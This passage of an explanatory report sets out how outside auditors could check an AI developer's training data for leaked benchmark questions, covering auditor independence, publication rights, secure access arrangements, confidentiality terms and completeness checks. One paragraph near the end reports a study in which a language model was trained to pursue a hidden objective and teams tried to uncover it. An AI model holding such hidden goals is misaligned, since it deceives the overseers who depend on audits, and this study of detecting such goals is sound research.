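The financial auditing profession has had longer to work on auditor independence. The energy company Enron hid large debts in partnerships that it kept off its accounts, and went bankrupt in December 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, was one of the five largest accounting firms in the world. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for consulting and other work. Andersen's staff shredded Enron documents as the investigation approached, and a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice. The US Supreme Court overturned the verdict in 2005, but by then Andersen had lost its clients and stopped auditing.

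Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The act bars auditors from selling bookkeeping, the design of financial computer systems and several other services to the companies they audit, though they may still sell tax advice if the client's audit committee approves. This committee, made up of independent directors, also hires the auditor and sets the fee, which managers had often done before. The partner who leads an audit must hand it over after five years, and senior audit staff must wait a year before taking certain top financial jobs at a client.

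The act also created the PCAOB, which registers audit firms, inspects their work and can fine them. Listed companies and brokers fund it through a compulsory fee. Its inspectors are thus paid from something like Gujarat's central pool, but the audited company still chooses and pays its audit firm. Duflo and colleagues note that three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US market regulator, spoke in favor of forcing companies to change auditors periodically, but Congress left this out of the act. The European Union later adopted such a rule, usually with a ten-year limit that countries can extend. Gujarat's three-year limit suggests that such a rule does little good if the company also picks the next firm.

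Inspectors still find a lot of poor work. In its 2023 inspections, the PCAOB judged that in about 46% of the audits it reviewed, the firm had not gathered enough evidence for its opinion. The board deliberately picks riskier audits, so the rate across all audits is probably lower, and an inadequate audit does not mean that the accounts were wrong. Auditors have also cheated on inspections. KPMG, one of the four largest firms, hired PCAOB staff and got confidential lists from them of the audits that the board planned to inspect. In 2019 it paid $50 million to settle charges over this and over cheating on internal training exams. The auditor of a corpus would have the same reason to find out which parts of its work will be re-checked, and re-checks lose their value if the auditor knows this in advance.

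The limits on consulting are the easiest of these reforms to copy, and AI audits need them. Many firms with the staff to search a huge corpus also sell other services to AI companies or help businesses use AI products. An auditor with a large consulting contract could lose far more than its audit fee by publishing unfavorable findings.

### The right to publish

An honest finding doesn't help outsiders if the developer can suppress it. METR's inquiry at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 shows what terms a well-known evaluator could get. The inquiry examined how OpenAI's AI agents behaved in a security incident rather than benchmark contamination, but it is a rare case in which the evaluator published its terms.

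METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that three researchers, one of them from another nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They and OpenAI had agreed on seven questions. Six were closely based on questions METR had already published, and OpenAI asked for the seventh. The scope excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and of its own investigation. METR took no fee, but it accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for its analysis. The researchers could not query the main model involved or look through OpenAI's systems themselves, so they had to request data and rely on what the company supplied.

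METR had the right to describe the scope and terms of the work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information from the report. The two sides tried to agree on wording to tell readers where OpenAI had removed information. METR kept the right to state at the top of the report whether any important cuts remained unexplained, and it stated that none did. METR also changed some of the report's emphasis and tone after comments from OpenAI.

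These terms worked better in practice than they might suggest. When METR complained that the first set of records, which OpenAI had selected, was incomplete, OpenAI invited the researchers back and gave them a much larger set. But even an unpaid auditor may want to be invited again. METR wrote that its work depends on good relations with AI companies, and that it had worried about discouraging them from inviting outsiders in future. These concerns affected its judgment calls during drafting and redaction, although it stands by its conclusions.

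Three weeks after METR's report, the AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition that includes METR, published an open letter on outside evaluators who would work inside AI companies. Vennavally-Rao (2026), in *Canadian experts back call for independent watchdogs at the world’s top*, counted more than 100 signatories, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. According to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026), the signatories demand that evaluators be free to publish their results, protected from retaliation, and able to go directly to the company's board. They also want evaluators to have the same access to systems, data and tools as the company's own assessors, and each company to admit several evaluators with different specialties. Some of the groups behind the letter would do this work themselves, so it is partly an opening position in a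 negotiation. Its demands are still reasonable, and access to data on those terms would presumably include the training corpus.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI called for "editorial independence". Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews, a fight over what* (2026), citing two people familiar with the talks, reports that both companies were privately asking for more control. They feared that findings would reveal trade secrets and that evaluators would take what they had learned to a rival. The parties discussed having company employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators from working inside two labs at the same time. Another person, who knew about earlier dealings with the labs, told Reuters that arguments over redactions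 arise because the information outsiders need to judge a model's risk can also be what the company regards as crucial intellectual property.

Stan (2026) reports in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control until at least October 5, but that Anthropic's position in some of its talks seemed to have shifted by October 8. Anthropic replied that evaluators it has worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish. It keeps the right to review and approve reports from new evaluators while they learn how its models work. OpenAI denied wanting to approve whole reports. It said that it usually removes confidential details and that evaluators can tell readers when it has made large cuts.

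Anthropic's distinction is somewhat reasonable, since a new firm may not recognize a trade secret. But it also gives Anthropic the most control over the firms with the least standing to object. A firm that has to earn its freedom by working with the company may also learn which findings cause trouble.

The conflict over secrets should be milder in a contamination audit than in a safety evaluation. A safety evaluator may have to explain how a model works to justify a conclusion. A rival would learn almost nothing useful from the statement that three of 500 FieldMath questions appear in Heron 2's training data. Other details are more sensitive, such as the name of the company that supplied the dataset containing those questions. A contract could therefore let the developer remove such details but forbid it to change or remove the verdict, the number of matches or the description of what the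 auditor could not examine.

### Remedies and what they cost

Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that the leading developers pay into a common fund, similar to Gujarat's central pool. It suggests that the Frontier Model Forum, an association of those developers, convene the founding members and provide the initial funding. The auditor would then not depend on a single client, but if the Forum also ran the fund, the developers would still collectively choose who audits them, so a separate body would have to assign the audits. Proper audits would also cost more. In Gujarat, the flat fee was almost twice what plants had been paying, not counting the cost of re-checks.

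Random assignment prevents a developer from shopping around for an auditor, but also from rejecting a firm it considers careless with secrets or incompetent. A sensible compromise would let the developer exclude firms before the draw for stated reasons, such as work for a competitor. If few firms are qualified, a handful of objections could leave only one candidate.

Stricter rules on conflicts of interest would shrink the pool further. Banning evaluators from working inside two labs at once protects secrets, but it leaves them dependent on one lab for access and perhaps for income. A waiting period between jobs makes sense for people who have seen a company's training data, but it would discourage some of the best candidates, who could earn more at a lab.

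Another way to protect independence is to have many auditors, none of whom needs a particular developer's goodwill. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) contrasts a small group of evaluators inside the companies with a large body of outsiders who have more independence but less access. It found that for some audits, such as estimating whether a model treats two groups differently, more queries and computing power helped more than deeper access to the model. In a contamination audit, they are less able to make up for limited access, since queries alone cannot rule out contamination.

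Some evaluators already insist on a version of a firm right to publish. SecureBio, which assesses AI models for biological risks, publishes its own report or statement alongside the company's where disclosure is appropriate, so that nobody takes its findings out of context. Such a right has no downside for the auditor, but it burdens the developer, which may respond by not inviting auditors at all. Only a legal duty to be audited, or customers who refuse to trust unaudited scores, would remove that option.

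Alder Labs has no pool to pay into and no authority to assign it an auditor, but it could copy part of the design. It could ask a university to draw the auditor at random from several qualified firms, none of which works for the owner of FieldMath or for a rival. It could put the whole fee in escrow before the search begins, payable whatever the result, and agree to buy nothing else from the firm for two years. The contract could limit Alder Labs' redactions to a written list of secrets. A second firm, drawn in the same way, could then repeat part of the search without notice. Alder Labs would probably find the second firm hardest to accept, because another group of outsiders would see its training data.

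## Ways to give an auditor access while keeping the data secret

Alder Labs can let an auditor search its training data without giving the auditor a copy. It could run the search itself and report the results, run a program the auditor sends, or seat the auditor at a locked-down computer in its offices. These methods all expose less of the data than a copy would, but the auditor has to rely on Alder Labs for things the auditor can't check.

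Researchers call this structured access, which means giving people controlled use of a sensitive asset through set procedures instead of giving them a copy. Toby Shevlane introduced the term in 2022 for letting people use an AI model without publishing it. In 2023, Benjamin Bucknall and Robert Trager applied the idea to outside researchers, who often need to do more with a model than send it questions. All three wrote mainly about models, but the idea suits training data at least as well.

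Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that auditors should see a model's internal workings and have "outside-the-box" access to information about how the developer built it, including code, documentation, internal test results and training data. Most outside audits of leading models had used black-box access, in which the auditor sends inputs and reads outputs. Outside-the-box access helps an auditor design better tests and trace a fault to its cause. For example, researchers who searched widely used training datasets found child abuse material that others had overlooked.

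Casper and colleagues mention contamination only briefly, but their argument applies especially strongly to contamination audits, because the auditor is checking a claim about the data itself.

Technical controls, secure rooms and contracts might reduce the risk of leaks to about the level that developers already accept from their own employees, whom rivals regularly try to hire. However, a company may have less leverage over a visiting auditor than over its own staff. There is a precedent in nuclear inspection, where the International Atomic Energy Agency sends more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries into sensitive facilities. Secure hardware and cryptographic proofs might eventually let an outsider confirm that an agreed program ran on agreed data without seeing that data, but the four arrangements below need only ordinary computers and contracts.

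### The developer runs the auditor's script

The arrangement that exposes the least is the common protocol that Zhang and colleagues proposed to developers. It has three steps:

1. The outside researchers publish the test questions and a set of scripts.
2. The developer runs the main script on its private corpus, which produces overlap figures for each test question.
3. The researchers combine these into figures for each benchmark and publish them.

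The developer runs the search, which requires the most computation because a corpus is often several terabytes in size. The researchers can then try different ways of combining the resulting figures without asking the developer to search again.

Zhang and colleagues wrote a version for the benchmarks in HELM, a collection of language model tests. The script loads every 13-gram in the test questions into memory, reads through the corpus, and marks each 13-gram that it meets there. It treats questions and reference answers separately. If $G(x)$ is the set of n-grams in a question or answer $x$, and $G(D)$ is the set in the whole corpus, two of its three measures are

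$$\text{binary}=\min\big(|G(x)\cap G(D)|,\,1\big),\qquad \text{Jaccard}=\frac{|G(x)\cap G(D)|}{|G(x)|}.$$

The third, token overlap, is the share of the text's tokens that lie inside at least one matching n-gram. The paper's example uses a 12-word sentence and runs of three words instead of 13. Three of the sentence's ten runs appear in the training data, and together they cover seven different words. Binary overlap is therefore 1, Jaccard overlap is 3/10 and token overlap is 7/12. In the published figures, a question is a "possible" overlap if it or its answer has any match, and a "likely" overlap if both have a token overlap of at least 0.8.

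Almost all the developers involved would share figures for individual questions, but not which question each figure belonged to or which n-grams matched. One was willing to share the matching n-grams, which let the researchers calculate everything else themselves. Another had run only an early version of the check that gave a yes or no for each question, and the researchers never managed to get it rerun.

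An auditor can conclude more if the results include the matched text and the question numbers. Zhang and colleagues found that LSAT questions matched a public corpus on the stock phrase "Which one of the following could be a complete and accurate list". An auditor who sees only that a question has a match can't tell whether the match is a stock phrase or a leaked question. Without question numbers, nobody can rescore the model on the questions that did not match.

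The companies Writer, Meta and Cohere showed interest in the protocol, but few developers took part. Zhang and colleagues blame a lack of incentives. Writer's experience suggests that developers have little incentive because a company that reports overlap looks worse than a rival that publishes nothing. Writer ran the script on its pretraining and instruction-tuning data and reported some overlap with 13 of 27 test sets, though much of that overlap may have been harmless.

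Alder Labs could use this arrangement with one change to the script, which would have to score each document separately. Zhang and colleagues compare each question with the whole corpus at once, so a question could reach 50% token overlap from fragments on several unrelated web pages. Alder's assertion requires the matching text to be in a single document. The output would be 1,000 sets of figures, one for each of the 500 questions and 500 solutions.

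The auditor would have to trust Alder Labs to run the script unchanged, on the right data, and to report what it printed, because a dishonest developer could make up better numbers.

Little could leak from Alder Labs, but a script that searches for test questions can search for any other text. Someone who listed passages from novels as "questions" would learn whether Alder had trained on them, so the contract should limit the search to named benchmarks. The benchmark could also leak to the developer. This doesn't matter for FieldMath, which is public, but an auditor who sent a developer secret questions would be giving it material it should not train on.

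### The developer reviews and runs the auditor's code

Two nonprofits, OpenMined and EleutherAI, demonstrated a more flexible arrangement. EleutherAI acted as the developer and hosted a private dataset, and an outside evaluator searched it through PySyft, OpenMined's software for analyzing data without seeing it. OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs' training data* describes the steps. The evaluator received mock data with the same structure as the real data but invented contents, wrote a search program, tested it on the mock data and submitted it for review. EleutherAI could ask for changes before approving the program. After approving it, EleutherAI ran the program on the real data and returned the results.

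The evaluator searched for biological information, not test questions. The dataset contained more than 200,000 documents, mostly ordinary web text, plus a private collection from the UK's AI Safety Institute with many documents about biological agents. The search used a soil bacterium (*Bacillus subtilis*), the influenza virus and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV) as harmless stand-ins for dangerous pathogens. The program scored documents by how often they used a search term and gave more weight to terms that were rare elsewhere.

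The organizers knew which documents the search should find, so they could measure its precision (the share of flagged documents that were correct) and its recall (the share of correct documents that were flagged).

| Search term | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| "subtilis" | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| "RSV" | 0.11 | 0.60 |
| "influenza" | 0.21 | 0.57 |

About nine in ten of the documents the search flagged for "RSV" were false matches, and it missed 40% of the true ones. The organizers chose a simple method because they wanted to demonstrate the access procedure, not the search, so these figures are weak evidence of how well a serious search would do. They do show the danger of designing a search without seeing the real data. In a real audit, nobody would know which documents were true matches, and OpenMined concludes that evaluators need to measure how well a search works before they send it.

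EleutherAI, the host, checked the output as well as the code. It inspected the roughly 60 documents that the search flagged and released only a summary. Checking the output matters because a program's results can contain hidden text that a reviewer may not anticipate from the code. But it also lets a developer withhold an awkward finding. Alder Labs and its auditor could avoid most disputes by agreeing on the form of the output in advance, such as a list of question numbers with match scores. Casper and colleagues suggest that someone should rule on a developer's objections to particular requests, which would also be useful here.

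Unlike a fixed script, this arrangement lets the auditor adapt the search after seeing the first results. But the auditor sees real documents only if the developer releases them. The auditor has to trust that the mock data resembles the real documents, and that the developer ran the approved code on the promised data. OpenMined lists this last problem as future work. The review also lets the developer see in advance what the auditor will search for, so a dishonest developer could remove those documents from the hosted copy first.

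The demonstration took place under easy conditions. EleutherAI was a willing partner with nothing to lose from the result, and the dataset was tiny by industry standards.

### The auditor searches in the developer's offices

Copyright lawsuits provide the best record of outsiders searching a large company's private training data. In 2024, authors suing OpenAI in California, including Sarah Silverman and Ta-Nehisi Coates, won the right to inspect its training data. Futurism described this as the first time OpenAI had let an outside party see the data. According to Law360's *Order Lays Out Security Details For ChatGPT Discovery* (2024), the inspection would take place in a secure room, on a computer isolated from the internet.

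The New York Times, the Daily News and other newspapers negotiated similar terms in their case against OpenAI, and a judge approved them in October 2024. The *Stipulation and Order re: Training Data Inspection Protocol* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2024) let OpenAI choose the site, which could be its San Francisco offices or another secure location. The newspapers' lawyers and experts had to give five days' notice and could visit on business days from 8:30 to 5:00. OpenAI also had to make a reasonable effort to keep the data available day and night for long searches. The inspectors received a directory of the datasets in advance and worked on a laptop that could connect only to the computer holding the data. They could request their own search software seven days ahead, and OpenAI could not unreasonably refuse.

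Inspectors had to leave phones, cameras, drives and other recording devices outside the room. They could type notes on a separate computer and take these away each evening under supervision, but could not copy any training text into them. To take out an extract, they had to save it in a designated folder with its file name and line numbers. OpenAI then had seven business days to release it or object, and if the two sides could not agree, the court would decide. OpenAI could watch from outside the room, but only to prevent copying, and had to provide an unmonitored room nearby for private discussion. Each inspector signed a nondisclosure agreement, and on every visit showed photo identification and signed a log.

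The order explicitly allowed inspectors to write down the number of matches, match scores and file names. An auditor could do most of its work under this rule, because a contamination finding consists largely of match counts.

These terms have become fairly standard. In March 2025, the same court approved nearly identical terms for post-training data held by Microsoft, in a second *Stipulation and Order re: Training Data Inspection Protocol* (2025). The *Bartz v Anthropic stipulation re training data* (2025) allowed authors to inspect Anthropic's data at its San Francisco offices or at another secure place Anthropic chose.

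The New York inspection went badly at first. In a joint letter to the judge on November 1, 2024, the newspaper plaintiffs wrote that their lawyers and experts had already spent 27 person-days on it and were "nowhere near done". They had found millions of their articles, but they counted nearly a dozen interruptions in the first week and complained that OpenAI had refused or delayed some software and shut down searches in progress.

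In the same letter, OpenAI said it had organized hundreds of terabytes of text for the inspectors, set up a powerful computer and installed hundreds of tools. It said badly formed searches had overwhelmed the file system, and that the interruptions stopped once the consultants followed basic advice on managing the machine's resources. It also complained of hundreds of irrelevant requests, including one for software that did not exist.

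Two weeks later, the newspapers lost part of their work. According to their lawyers' letter to the judge, quoted in MediaPost's *AI Data Wipe*, on November 14 OpenAI engineers erased all the programs and search results on one of the two virtual machines set aside for the inspection. (A virtual machine is a share of a larger computer that behaves like a separate one.) Karpan (2024), in *NYT To OpenAI*, reports that the lawyers called the erasure accidental and said it lost a week's worth of results. The legal teams had spent more than 150 hours searching since the start of the month, according to Dataconomy's *OpenAI reportedly deleted evidence in NY Times copyright lawsuit* (2024). OpenAI recovered most of the data, but without its folder structure and file names, so the newspapers could not use it to trace where their articles appeared. The Mealey's article *OpenAI Disputes Claim It Ruined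 News Plaintiffs AI Search Results* (2024) describes the dispute that followed over whether OpenAI had deleted evidence or only reformatted it in a way that let the newspapers rerun their searches.

A later dispute raises a more serious problem for auditors. OpenAI told the court in September 2024 that it did "not currently have tools" to search the datasets efficiently, which was one reason the court had the newspapers search the data themselves. In a July 2026 motion for sanctions, the News Plaintiffs (2026) allege that this was false. They claim that an OpenAI witness revealed in April 2026 that the company could search its training data for their articles and had already done so, starting before the first of them sued. The motion gives only one side's case, and the public version blacks out much of the testimony. Whether or not the allegation is true, the inspectors had no way to check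 what OpenAI told them about its own tools.

An audit should be easier than these inspections in some ways. Alder's auditor would be searching for 1,000 short texts, while the newspapers were searching for nearly 20 million works, and Alder would have chosen to take part. However, the newspapers had a judge who could order OpenAI to cooperate. Without one, an auditor would need a contract that names someone to settle disputes quickly.

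An on-site auditor can open documents, investigate unexpected results and check whether a match is a leaked question or a stock phrase. The auditor still has to trust that the directory is accurate and that the developer's machine runs the searches properly. The main risk to secrecy is what the auditor remembers. Even under strict rules about phones, an auditor could remember the directory of the corpus, which comes close to the recipe that Alder Labs paid so much to develop.

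### The auditor holds a copy

An auditor with its own copy of the corpus could search it for months without anyone watching. It could repeat a search when a critic objected, or let a second firm check the work without another visit. It could also search for secret test questions without revealing them to the developer, and no engineer at Alder Labs could erase its results. It would still have to check that the copy was complete.

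A US court has ordered similar access to a single dataset. Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025), a law firm's account of AI discovery disputes, describes a case in which the authors suing OpenAI asked for all of a dataset called English Colang. The court ordered OpenAI to produce the complete dataset despite the company's concerns about data security. To limit the risk, the court let OpenAI keep the dataset's size and technical details out of the public record and told the parties to file a security plan under seal.

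People rarely propose giving an auditor a copy of a whole corpus. Size alone is not a convincing reason against it, although OpenAI told the New York court that its data was "far too voluminous to produce". A corpus of 300 terabytes would fit on fifteen 20-terabyte drives, and a connection of 10 gigabits per second could transfer it in under three days.

Security and law are better reasons not to give the auditor a copy. A copy gives thieves a second place to attack, and the developer can't see who is using it. The supplier contracts, personal data and copyright claims that discourage developers from publishing a corpus also make it risky to hand one over. Auditors also have reasons to refuse a copy, because they would need security as good as an AI company's and could face damages far larger than their fee. For most audits, a more sensible arrangement would let the auditor take away only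 the documents that contain matches, as the New York order does with extracts.

### What a nondisclosure agreement has to cover

The agreement should cover the audit firm and named people, including any specialists the firm consults, and each person should sign it. It can also give people different levels of access. The *Modified Stipulated Protective Order in Books cases* (2025), from the authors' litigation against OpenAI, has an ordinary confidential category, a stricter "attorneys' eyes only" category for material whose disclosure would risk serious harm, and a separate category for source code. An audit could similarly show match counts to the whole team but let only two or three people open the documents.

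An audit in a secure room needs a list of what the auditor may take out without permission. For Alder Labs, this could include the number of matches, the question numbers and match scores, the stage of training in which each match occurred, and anything else the auditor needs to publish its verdict. Other material would need approval within a fixed time. If the list is too short, the auditor may reach a conclusion that it can't support in public.

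Deciding what the auditor may keep is harder, because the developer wants the auditor to destroy everything and the auditor needs evidence in case someone challenges its finding. In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires financial auditors to keep their working papers for at least seven years. An auditor of AI training data could keep its programs, logs and counts, and leave the matching documents under seal with a third party. After what happened in New York, the agreement should also require the developer to back up the auditor's work and not delete any of it.

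Casper and colleagues point to finance for rules on conflicts of interest. Financial auditors get confidentiality training and sign terms written for each client, and the law forbids them from profiting from what they learn. The agreement with Alder Labs should forbid the auditor from using what it learns to advise a rival, train a model or trade shares.

The confidentiality agreement must also cover illegal material. It should never oblige an auditor to hide child abuse images, so it should state which crimes the auditor must report, to whom, and whether to tell the developer first. Pirated books are a more difficult case. Few developers would give access to an auditor who was free to tip off publishers, so the agreement could reasonably require the auditor to keep quiet about possible copyright claims unless an authority or a court asks.

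A court may well order an auditor to disclose what it holds, and a private contract does not override a court order. The usual clause therefore requires the auditor to warn the developer at once, give it time to object and hand over only what the court demands. The News Plaintiffs say they went through at least fourteen motions and eleven hearings before requesting sanctions, and litigants that determined would want the records of an auditor who had already searched the data. This is probably the strongest reason for a developer to refuse to give an auditor a full copy of the corpus, since the auditor could then disclose all of it. An auditor who had kept only match counts for 500 mathematics problems would have almost nothing to disclose.

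### Whether deeper access leads to better audits

The clearest evidence for deeper access comes from an auditing game that Samuel Marks and colleagues ran in 2025. They trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and challenged four teams to discover it. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the team that could only query the model failed. Goyal and colleagues cite the result as evidence that access matters. But only four teams took part, and because the successful ones had both the weights and the data, the result can't show how much the data contributed.

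Goyal and colleagues ran larger experiments that varied computing power, "data" and access to the model's internals. They use "data" to mean the number of queries to the model or, for one task, the number of its replies available to study. They never varied access to training data, so their results apply only indirectly to searching a corpus.

The most relevant task was to detect a developer that secretly answers a query with the model's response to a different input. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, detection stayed at about 0.5 when the auditor saw only the model's final predictions, however many queries it made. Access to all the internal layers raised the score to about 0.7 on average. A developer could cheat in a similar way by returning search results from the wrong data, and asking for more results would not expose it. The experiment used very small models with five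 inputs, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

In a third task, detecting lies by large language models, access to one internal layer improved detection by 0.13 on the same scale, but each further layer added 0.01 or less. Detectors with full access scored 0.99 on the kinds of lies they were trained on, but only 0.67 on other kinds.

In a contamination audit, deeper access helps the auditor adapt the search, judge doubtful matches and notice if someone has run the script on the wrong data. If everyone is honest, the same script will produce the same count on Alder's servers as on the auditor's, so deeper access is most valuable when readers have reason to distrust the developer. A firm with a strong record might need to offer less access.

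On-site inspection would suit Alder Labs best. Alder's claim is narrow enough to check in a few visits, and a rival three points behind would not be satisfied with figures that Alder had produced itself. In every arrangement, the auditor must also establish that the data it searches is the data Alder used, a requirement the table leaves out.

| Arrangement | What the auditor sees | What it takes on trust | What could leak |
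|---|---|---|---|
| Developer runs a fixed script (Zhang and colleagues) | overlap figures, sometimes without question numbers | that the developer ran the script unchanged and reported the true output | whether chosen texts are in the corpus; any secret test questions |
| Developer reviews and runs the auditor's code (OpenMined and EleutherAI) | mock data and approved results | that the mock data is realistic and the approved code ran on the real data | text hidden in the results; any secret test questions |
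| Auditor searches on site (the New York newspapers) | the documents themselves, under supervision | that the directory is accurate and the developer's machine works properly | what inspectors remember about sources and mixture; any secret test questions loaded onto the machine |
| Auditor holds a copy (ordered for one OpenAI dataset) | everything in the copy, without supervision | little beyond the completeness of the copy | the entire corpus, through theft, misuse or a court order |

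## Checking that the data shown is the data used

The auditor can search every document in Alder Labs' secure room and still miss leaked test questions, because some of Heron 2's training data may not be in the room. Finding ten FieldMath questions would show that Alder's claim is false even if other data is missing, but a search that finds none covers only the data Alder supplied. Checking for missing data is the hardest step in the audit, because the auditor has to look for datasets that nobody has mentioned.

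### Existence and completeness

Financial auditors treat existence (the items in the records are real) and completeness (nothing is missing from the records) as separate assertions. The PCAOB tells auditors to consider whether a procedure tests for overstatement or understatement, and a procedure that suits one can be useless for the other. For example, checking that every item on a stock list is in the warehouse won't reveal a pallet that was left off the list.

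To find a pallet that is missing from the stock list, the auditor has to start from the goods. In a teaching case in McGraw Hill's *Willis & Adams International*, the auditor picks items that staff have tagged in the warehouse and looks for them on the stock list. This test, known as "floor to sheet", checks that the list is complete. The auditor then picks items from the list and traces them back to the tags to check that they exist. An older auditing standard, reproduced in Chartered Accountants Ireland's *Auditing and Assurance Standards and Guidance*, also suggests tracing in both directions.

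For training data, completeness means that the developer shows the auditor everything the model trained on. Completeness matters more here than existence, because a dataset that Alder shows the auditor but never used can't have raised a score. The auditor still needs to check existence, because a developer could leave out one dataset and show an unused one in its place to reach the right total.

A training run is harder to audit than a warehouse, where the goods are still there when the auditor arrives. Heron 2 finished training on August 31, 2026, so an auditor who comes in October can examine only the stored files, the logs and the model itself. Alder's own staff and software produced the logs, and the PCAOB expects auditors to test whether information from the company is accurate and complete, or to test the company's controls over it. The auditor therefore has to check the logs as well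 as the list of datasets.

### Where test questions can enter outside the main corpus

Most of a language model's training tokens come from a few very large collections of web pages, books and code, which a developer is unlikely to forget. Smaller sources are easier to overlook, and some of them are more likely to contain test questions.

| Source | How test questions can get in | Where to look for evidence |
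|---|---|---|
| Purchased data | a supplier that charges per problem copies published ones | contracts and invoices |
| Synthetic data | a model that Alder uses to write practice problems repeats questions it has memorized | prompts and output files of that model |
| Stored user conversations | outsiders test an earlier Heron model on FieldMath, and Alder keeps what they typed | records of exports from the user database |
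| Fine-tuning sets | contractors borrow questions from public tests | the contractors' instructions and submissions |
| Reinforcement learning tasks | staff turn a benchmark into practice tasks, because it already has answers that a program can check | code repositories |
| Earlier models | the new model starts from weights that have already learned the questions | saved copies of the model from each stage |

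The last source, an earlier model that the new one starts from, is the easiest to overlook because every dataset used for the new model can be clean. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), which proposes a public trust to license training data, gives the example of a developer that trains first on its own scraped data and then on the trust's data. Alder says that Heron 2 did not start from an earlier model, and the auditor has to check this claim too.

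Different teams may run these stages and keep their own records. If record-keeping is as poor as Zhang and colleagues suspect, even an honest company's first list is likely to have gaps.

### The inventory and the logs

The auditor begins with an inventory of every dataset used to train the model. Each entry should list the dataset's source, version, size in tokens, storage location, training stage, and number of passes during training. Alder's engineers would write the first draft. The auditor then compares it with records that other people kept for other reasons. If the accounts department paid for 40,000 mathematics problems that match nothing on the inventory, the inventory is incomplete. The auditor should also ask suppliers what they delivered, since the PCAOB regards evidence from a knowledgeable outsider as generally more reliable than evidence from the company alone.

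The inventory must also cover every training run that changed the weights. A run starts from one saved copy of the model, called a checkpoint, and ends with another. The auditor should be able to trace the released weights back to the random numbers with which training began, matching the start of each run to the end of the one before. A gap suggests that a run is missing from the inventory or that training started from an existing model.

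The auditor then traces documents between the training logs and the supplied data in both directions, much as a stock auditor checks the warehouse floor against the stock list. Starting from the logs, the auditor picks training steps, identifies the documents the model processed in them, and looks for those documents in the data Alder supplied. This tests whether Alder has left anything out. Starting from the files, the auditor picks documents and looks for the training steps that used them, which can reveal documents that were supplied but never used in training. The auditor should also pick files from Alder's storage that are not on the inventory and ask what they were for.

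If the logs list each document, software can trace every entry. But a log may record only the dataset names and the random seed, the number that determined how the software shuffled the datasets. The auditor then has to rerun the loading software to reconstruct the order, which may be practical only for a sample of steps. If 1% of the steps used documents Alder did not supply, a random sample of 300 steps would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of those steps. If only one step in a million used such documents, the chance would be 0.03%.

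### Reconciling the token counts

The auditor can also add up the inventory and compare the total with the logs. If dataset $i$ contains $n_i$ tokens and the model went through it $r_i$ times, the logs should show a total of

$$T=\sum_i n_i r_i.$$

Suppose the logs show 15.0 trillion tokens for Heron 2, while the inventory accounts for only 14.2 trillion. The gap of 0.8 trillion may be harmless. For example, the inventory may count a dataset of 0.4 trillion tokens once, although the model trained on it three times. Restarts can also inflate the total, because if a machine failed and training resumed from an earlier checkpoint, the logs may count the repeated steps twice.

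Until Alder explains the gap of 0.8 trillion tokens, the auditor can't rule out that it contains the FieldMath test. If all the questions and solutions come to 150,000 tokens, the gap could hold about 5.3 million copies. Even if Alder then accounts for all but 0.001% of the total, a difference an accountant would normally ignore, the remaining 150 million tokens could hold 1,000 copies. To rule out a single copy by counting, the auditor would need the totals to agree to within one part in 100 million.

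Counting tokens therefore catches only large omissions. It works better if the auditor counts each training stage separately, since a missing million tokens would be too small to notice in pretraining but would make up 1% of a fine-tuning set of 100 million. Counting can't detect substitution. If a developer replaced 150,000 tokens of ordinary web text with FieldMath but still listed the web text, the totals would match exactly.

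### Fingerprints taken during training

A file's fingerprint, or hash, is a short code computed from the file's contents. Changing a single character produces a different code, so an auditor who has fingerprints from the time of training can tell whether the files in the secure room have changed since. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) lists what a developer could record for each training run, including fingerprints of the datasets and logs, the version of the training code, and the random seeds. The developer signs this record and links it to the fingerprint of the finished model file, so that nobody can present one model's record as another's.

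*Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) describes a more detailed ledger. After each step, or at chosen checkpoints, the developer records which document IDs the model used and a fingerprint of the updated weights. The entries form a chain, so a later change to one of them changes the final code. An auditor makes four checks:

1. The list of document IDs produces the fingerprint that the developer recorded before training.
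2. The chain of entries leads to the recorded final code.
3. The first and last weight fingerprints belong to the expected starting weights and to the finished model.
4. The recorded test results are consistent with the entries.

A ledger that passes all four checks can still be false, because a developer can write a false entry at the time and leave it unchanged. The ledger's dataset fingerprint is also computed from the document IDs instead of the text, so someone could change a document's text without changing the fingerprint, unless the ID is itself computed from the text.

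Ideally, Alder would deposit its fingerprints with an outsider during training, since it could secretly replace any kept on its own servers. A mismatch would not prove bad faith, because Alder may have deleted documents after training in response to a copyright complaint or privacy request. The auditor would then need a record of each deletion, and preferably a sealed copy of the deleted documents.

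### Interviews and signed statements

Engineers can often explain a gap in the records faster than an auditor can work it out. The auditor should talk to them separately and ask open questions, such as where the mathematics problems came from and which datasets the team tried and dropped. Former employees may be worth finding too.

The PCAOB doesn't accept staff's answers to an auditor's questions as sufficient evidence on their own. Financial auditors also collect signed statements from managers, which the PCAOB treats as part of the evidence but not as a substitute for other procedures. A signature still has some value because the person who signs can't later blame a misunderstanding and may hesitate to lie.

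Accusations need the same care. An auditor should follow up leads like the anonymous post about Llama 4, but PCAOB's *AS 2401*, a standard on fraud, notes that someone who reports a fraud may be mistaken or have private motives.

### Evidence from the model itself

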